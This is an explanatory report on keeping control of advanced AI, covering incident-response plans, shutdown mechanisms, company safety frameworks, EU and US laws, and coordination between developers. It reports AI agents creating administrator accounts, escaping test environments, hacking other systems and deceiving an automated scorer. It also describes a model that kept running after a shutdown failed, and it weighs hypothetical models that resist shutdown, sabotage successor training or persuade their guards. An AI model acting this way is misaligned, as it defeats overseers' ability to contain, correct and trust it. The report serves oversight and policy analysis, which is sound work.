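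Somani and colleagues also want quick, flexible ways to contain a system. Ordinary cybersecurity tools are essential but may not be enough, and containment could fail if the system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Some preparation has begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAND has run four sessions of an exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council recommends a response to a "Robot Insurgency". China issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

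*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. It treats the two halves of the International Report's definition separately. People need a plan for responding when regaining control would be extremely costly, but they have to prepare beforehand for cases where it would be impossible, because no response will work then.

For costly cases, the plan treats accidents and adversarial AI systems differently. In an accident, many AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a stock market crash. The plan's remedy is a *circuit breaker*, which automatically separates the systems and lets people restart them quickly. Stock exchanges and nuclear reactors already have them. An adversarial system works against the response, so people escalate in deliberate steps. Each harsher step requires approval from more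 senior officials and stays in force until people have confirmed that the danger is over.

| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic off switches at one site | Watch the system more closely and isolate it |
| Class 1 | National shutdown of the affected AI systems | Shut down networks or groups of data centres |
| Class 2 | Coordinated shutdown across several countries | Shut down power and industrial production |

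A circuit breaker should disconnect the AI system if the breaker itself fails. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, so a research model kept running. If the model had needed a continuous signal to run, a failure in the signal's source would have stopped it.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it. Containment cuts the system off from what it needs to operate, such as computing power and networks, but it can run again if people restore these while it is still present. After an accident, people may only need to remove the faulty connection and restart everything in a limited "safe mode". An adversarial system could be much harder to remove, and the surest remedy might be to replace the affected equipment or leave it disconnected, at enormous cost.

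The plan does not explain how to tell an accident from an adversary, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges is a serious gap. The July attack would have been hard to classify because the agents cooperated in ways nobody intended, which looks like an accident, but they also pursued a plan and created administrator accounts for themselves. In such a case it seems best to isolate the systems at once, which suits both kinds of incident, and to be slow to reconnect them.

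### The options of last resort

Current models already run in many data centres, so cutting the power at one site would not be enough as a last resort, as Vox points out. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic responses to a rogue AI that had spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight it. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of them is reliable, and all could do catastrophic damage to the people they are meant to protect.

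This makes the earlier safeguards more important. It also affects the point at which loss of control becomes unrecoverable, because an action that would probably fail and might starve millions of people is hardly a feasible way to restore control.

### Preparing for cases where recovery would be impossible

Gruetzemacher proposes two kinds of resilience that people would have to build in advance. One keeps containment possible however capable an AI system becomes. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown mechanism that nobody can override through a computer network. Each measure would make recovery possible, though still difficult, in some situations where it would otherwise be impossible, which moves the point beyond which recovery is impossible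 further away.

The other kind of safeguard helps society survive its own emergency measures. Shutting down power or networks could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so leaders might hesitate until it was too late. Stores of food and medicine, and backup power for hospitals, would make the decision easier.

A simplified calculation shows how much difference this could make. It is worth acting on an alarm when:

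probability that the alarm is real > cost of acting ÷ damage that acting would prevent

Suppose closing a region's data centres costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if the alarm is real. Leaders should then close them if they think the alarm has more than a 10% chance of being real. If hospitals and banks have prepared to work without the data centres, closing them might cost only $2 billion, which would lower the threshold to 2%. The region could then respond earlier, on weaker evidence, without a better alarm.

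Gruetzemacher argues that resilience is politically easier to achieve than a pause in AI development. Resilience is also useful in storms and wars. But someone would first have to list every condition that keeps recovery possible, and it is unclear which organisation could do that. Countries would also have to cooperate, since a system could keep running in any country that had not prepared.

### Would these safeguards hold against a stronger system?

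People could still switch off every AI system in these experiments. A safeguard that works on such a system may fail against a more capable one, and a long record of success could lead people to trust it just when it stops working. Stix and colleagues accept that this applies to their own method. They think future systems may persuade people to grant them more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody can foresee.

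How serious this is depends on what makes a safeguard work. Restricting an agent instead of deleting it works only if a particular model reacts in a particular way, and the next model may react differently. Keeping a machine off the network makes it safer largely regardless of the model's preferences. Gruetzemacher, drawing on work at RAND, argues that people do not have to outsmart a superintelligent system if their safeguards rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot overcome. The aim is to close the routes that would certainly work, so that the system has only routes that might fail or expose it, such as persuading people to help.

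The Effective Altruism Forum post *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* notes that infrastructure able to withstand a superintelligent attacker would also protect people from an obedient AI system controlled by a hostile government or company.

This is the best answer to the objection, but it is incomplete because Gruetzemacher's examples assume that systems which are secure today would also be secure against a superintelligence. Coded authorisations rely on mathematical problems being hard to solve, and most of these problems have never been proved hard. Physical limits can reduce the number of ways to escape control, but somebody still has to guard the physical switch, and a system might persuade or bribe that person.

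It would therefore be a mistake to assume that a safeguard that worked on one model will work on the next. The owner of the email agent could at first let each new model only read messages and write drafts, then allow it to send them once it too had passed the earlier tests. The drawback is that the most capable model would start with the least freedom, and an owner who had just paid for it might not want to wait.

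## What have AI companies and governments committed to?

Most promises about keeping control of advanced AI come from the companies that build it, and they can rewrite those promises. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and other developers followed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes these frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

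### Five companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes into the most detail about misaligned systems. Its current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and deceive people. Anthropic is concerned about sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely. For example, a model that helps to train its successor might tamper with the training, or with the evidence about whether the successor is safe. People could then cross the unrecoverable threshold while the AI systems still appeared to be under control.

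The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets capability thresholds called High and Critical for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too. The ability to undermine safeguards appears only in a list of topics for further research, which have no thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, does define loss of control, which includes being unable to shut a model down.

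Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. The framework treats misalignment together with AI's ability to do AI research. It tracks models' stealth (acting without overseers noticing) and situational awareness (understanding their own circumstances, such as whether they are in a test). The previous version drew attention to models that might resist shutdown, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

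Meta's and xAI's frameworks from 2025 are less detailed on this subject. Meta's covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not loss of control. xAI, now part of SpaceX, covered it using the limit on lying under pressure described earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that xAI relied on numerical benchmarks more than most developers did. California requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, so the 2025 texts may no longer describe what either company does.

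| Framework | What counts as loss of control | What triggers action | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of catastrophe | Enough access, reliance and ability to deceive; AI doubling the pace of AI progress | Staff, and outside reviewers in some cases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Includes being unable to shut a model down | High or Critical capability | Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a board committee | Company leaders |
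| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Misalignment, combined with AI research ability | Levels of stealth, situational awareness and research ability | Mostly internal bodies | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta, 2025 | Not covered | Serious help with cyberattacks or weapons | Staff | Senior leaders |
| xAI, 2025 | Covered, mainly through honesty | Lying in half of tests or more | Staff | Company leaders |

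At all five companies, the people who can stop a model also have a product to sell. OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if a major reason for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. That exception is sensible because such comparisons allow companies to gradually accept more risk.

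The independent analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the framework's new governance section as thin and criticises the framework's limited accountability to outsiders.

The thresholds mostly concern capability. None of them limits how often a model may resist shutdown, although tests such as SURVAIVAL could measure this. Two equally capable models therefore fall on the same side of a capability threshold, even if one protects itself far more readily.

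### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's explanation is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

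Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release in two situations. If it has a significant lead in building a "highly capable" model, it will wait until there is a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument strongly, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. The commitment is therefore weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

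Under Anthropic's policy, a model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. The threshold is crossed if AI either replaces all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined improvement is 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the pace would then mean an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year.

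On 9 November 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet this threshold. The next day it told US securities regulators that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear which model the stricter rules apply to.

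Deciding based on expectations is reasonable because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress shows up in test results. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only after it happened.

Meeting the threshold calls for monitoring but does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company would keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats from employees and AI systems, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans to do ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically, and write reports for at least one outside expert to review.

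Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A release pause protects the public from new models but does less to prevent sabotage, which Anthropic, in its policy, considers most likely to occur inside AI companies in the near term. Anthropic had also paused some training and evaluations around the start of September after finding unauthorised actions by agents (International Business Times, 2026, *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents*).

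### OpenAI's two pauses

Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI stopped the research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety.

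OpenAI's monitoring also alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

The September breach tested this rule a month later. A person began reviewing the alarm after three minutes, but stopping the model took about two hours longer than the rule allowed, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's new procedures. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

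### A halt within 35 seconds

On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI work. The announcement is listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page. Research models stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The system acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. Most of the delay comes from a stored permission that the computers check before letting a model continue, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The leading research models also stop if Control Room itself fails.

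The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor orders a halt. If OpenAI detected another breach after 15 minutes and staff took the full 30 minutes to review it, the model would run for about 46 minutes. If the halt were ordered automatically on detection, the model would run for less than 16 minutes. A faster switch would have made almost no difference in July, because nobody knew then that it was needed.

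### Reviews before wider use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 reports that models are trained without internet access behind three layers of isolation, which teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get through. Research can involve larger groups of agents than ordinary use does. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

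Letting employees use a model removes much of the protection that isolation provided. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and business systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. It requires tests of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor it, and the company monitors everything the model does. But a model that behaved well only because it recognised the tests would still gain access to these systems.

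OpenAI also wants a safety case for each major training run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most capable models. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It has published initial guidelines and is still working on a framework.

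These changes respond directly to what went wrong in July and September. However, OpenAI designed them, decides whether they are working and can withdraw them. In August, it said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring them together.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties apply even to companies that have not signed the voluntary Code of Practice. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

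Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They have to:

1. Describe how the model could cause the harm.
2. Test the model, trying hard to bring out its abilities, and usually let independent evaluators test it too.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe the harm is.
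4. Compare the result with limits that they set in advance.
5. Report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

If a model's risk is above the limit, the company must reduce the risk or keep the model off the market. But each company sets its own limit, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both comply.

The Code comes closer than most other rules to naming self-preservation, because it lists a model's resistance to having its goals changed as a possible source of loss of control. A signatory that tested only for hacking skill would therefore leave out something it is supposed to consider under the Code.

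Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself outside the company's systems, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The deadline does not help much if a company is slow to notice its model's involvement. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until a week after the attack ended, so the five days would have begun only then.

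The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%…* (2026).

The first test may come soon. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October it had reportedly already asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent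 hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The July agents ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover the testing stage, when this year's worst known failures happened.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

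A company's voluntary promises can become legally binding once it puts them in the framework that California law requires, which gives companies a reason to promise less in that framework. Anthropic and OpenAI both have separate documents for legal compliance, so California cannot necessarily enforce a promise in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. This could happen if a model evades its developer's control, among other ways. Developers must also explain how they manage the risk of models getting around oversight inside the company, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of internal use.

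Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and did not happen in a test designed to provoke deception. The July attack injured nobody, but its agents deceived an automated scorer. Because this happened during a test designed to measure hacking, lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report it.

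### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful systems, as a supporter of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act points out in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Congress's official record lists the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917.

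A bipartisan House bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a deployed model caused catastrophic harm, and a company that defied the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Companies would also have to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

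The power to order a shutdown would probably not have applied in July, since OpenAI had not released the main model involved and the damage was limited. An order might also come too late if a model had already caused a catastrophe. A duty to report near misses would be more useful against an irreversible loss of control, because the government would learn of the danger while a shutdown could still work.

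Semafor also notes that capable models might resist the switch. The bill would be more effective if it required companies both to have a switch and to rehearse shutdowns on systems that have a reason to resist. In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026), but it had not become law by early December.

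### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The title is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The accord gained deadlines in December 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies may have to hire auditors a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Still, the accord covers Meta and SpaceX, whose 2025 frameworks included little on outside checks.

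### China's framework

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, addresses loss of control more directly than many Western documents. It describes a future AI that gathers outside resources, copies itself, seeks power and tries to take control from humans. The second version, from September 2025, adds preventing loss of control to its guiding principles.

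The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. China does have binding rules for AI services offered to the public, including security assessments and registration, but they mostly cover content and data. A Chinese developer could comply with them without testing whether its model resists shutdown.

The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei (2026) welcomes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could matter a great deal if an AI system spread across borders.

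### Which promises bind, and who can check them?

| Commitment | Is it binding? | Does it address resistance to control? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | No, unless a law adopts them | Some do, mostly as a capability | The company, and reviewers it admits |
| EU AI Act and Code | The Act is; signing the Code is voluntary | Yes, including resistance to changed goals | The Commission |
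| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, as evading control or oversight | State officials, partly from companies' own reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not law | Yes, by requiring a means of shutdown | The Department of Homeland Security |
| White House accord | No | Through internal controls | Auditors the companies hire |
| China's framework | No | Yes, as copying itself and seizing control | No dedicated body |

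Only the AI Act and SB 53 bind companies and also address loss of control, but both laws let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Authorities can punish a company for failing to make an assessment or for breaking its own rules, but they are less able to punish one that carefully follows weak rules.

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best example of an outside check. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's public report gave the acceleration as less than a factor of two. Zinner recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR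 thought the public version understated the acceleration.

The 1.97 figure is just below two, and most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. But readers of the public report could not have known how close the figure was. The review shows that outsiders can find something important if a company gives them access.

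However, METR depended on Anthropic for that access, and Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings relied on the removed material. Some of that material concerned forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its November decision on such forecasts, so the public cannot judge whether the decision was right.

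Anthropic has also begun to work with *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who have access like an employee's. Amodei wants the law to require them at every leading developer, and writes that the White House accord encourages similar steps. An embedded evaluator might have asked OpenAI in June why it was letting the test continue after an alert, whereas a reviewer who arrives months later can only find out that it did. But no current rule gives embedded evaluators the power to stop a model.

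### Why companies do not stop alone

Russell's explanation is that a chief executive who paused alone would lose the business and then the job. Anthropic gives a similar reason for weakening its promise to pause, and OpenAI says its own pauses hurt it competitively.

Whether companies could stop together depends on what each would do if it trusted the others to stop. Suppose two companies each choose to pause or continue. The numbers are invented ratings of how good each result is for the first company, including its interest in avoiding a disaster.

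| First company's choice | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 10 | 0 |
| Continue | 8 | 4 |

If the other company pauses, the first does best by pausing too. If the other continues, the first does best by continuing. Where p is the chance that the other pauses, pausing is better when:

10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)

This is true when p is above two-thirds. Each company needs good evidence that the other will pause, but neither needs to be forced to. If continuing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, perhaps because the winner would capture the whole market, the first company would do better to continue no matter what the other did. A promise to pause would then be useless without a penalty for breaking it.

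The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would stop if everyone else did, which fits the first version. If they mean it, outside checks could both catch cheating and give each company the evidence it needs to trust the others. But anyone who preferred the second version would also have good reason to say this.

If Russell's claim means that a company can never stop alone, this year's events show that it is too strong. OpenAI paused important work twice, and Anthropic has held back releases. But OpenAI's pauses each lasted about two weeks at most, and both followed serious incidents. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was also so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. We can't tell from these cases whether a company would give up a year's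 lead because of a danger that had not yet caused any harm.

Altman told staff that month that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The company has since proposed shared limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not decided where to set the limit or how a developer would pass. In its policy proposals, OpenAI also supports international rules for "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

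### Would it be legal to slow down together?

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, because customers then pay more for worse products. The Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on this basis on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown.

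Public statements can be evidence of an agreement, but people may also call for the same thing because they fear the same danger. The companies kept releasing competing models during those months, which makes a secret agreement to slow down harder to believe.

Even a weak antitrust lawsuit could discourage companies from talking to one another. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for discussions about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

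Antitrust guidance might be enough to let AI companies agree on shared safety tests. Courts are usually more tolerant of competitors that set technical standards together than of those that agree to limit output. A rule against training larger models until monitoring catches a given share of planted misbehaviour would be a safety standard, even if it slowed everyone down. An agreement to stop all training for six months would look much more like a cartel, and would be riskier for companies without the government's approval.

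A law would avoid most of this problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with one another. Amodei's outline for such a law includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a way to control the pace of the most advanced work. He still considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. A US speed limit would not apply to developers in China, so companies could object to it for the same reason they now object to pausing on their own.
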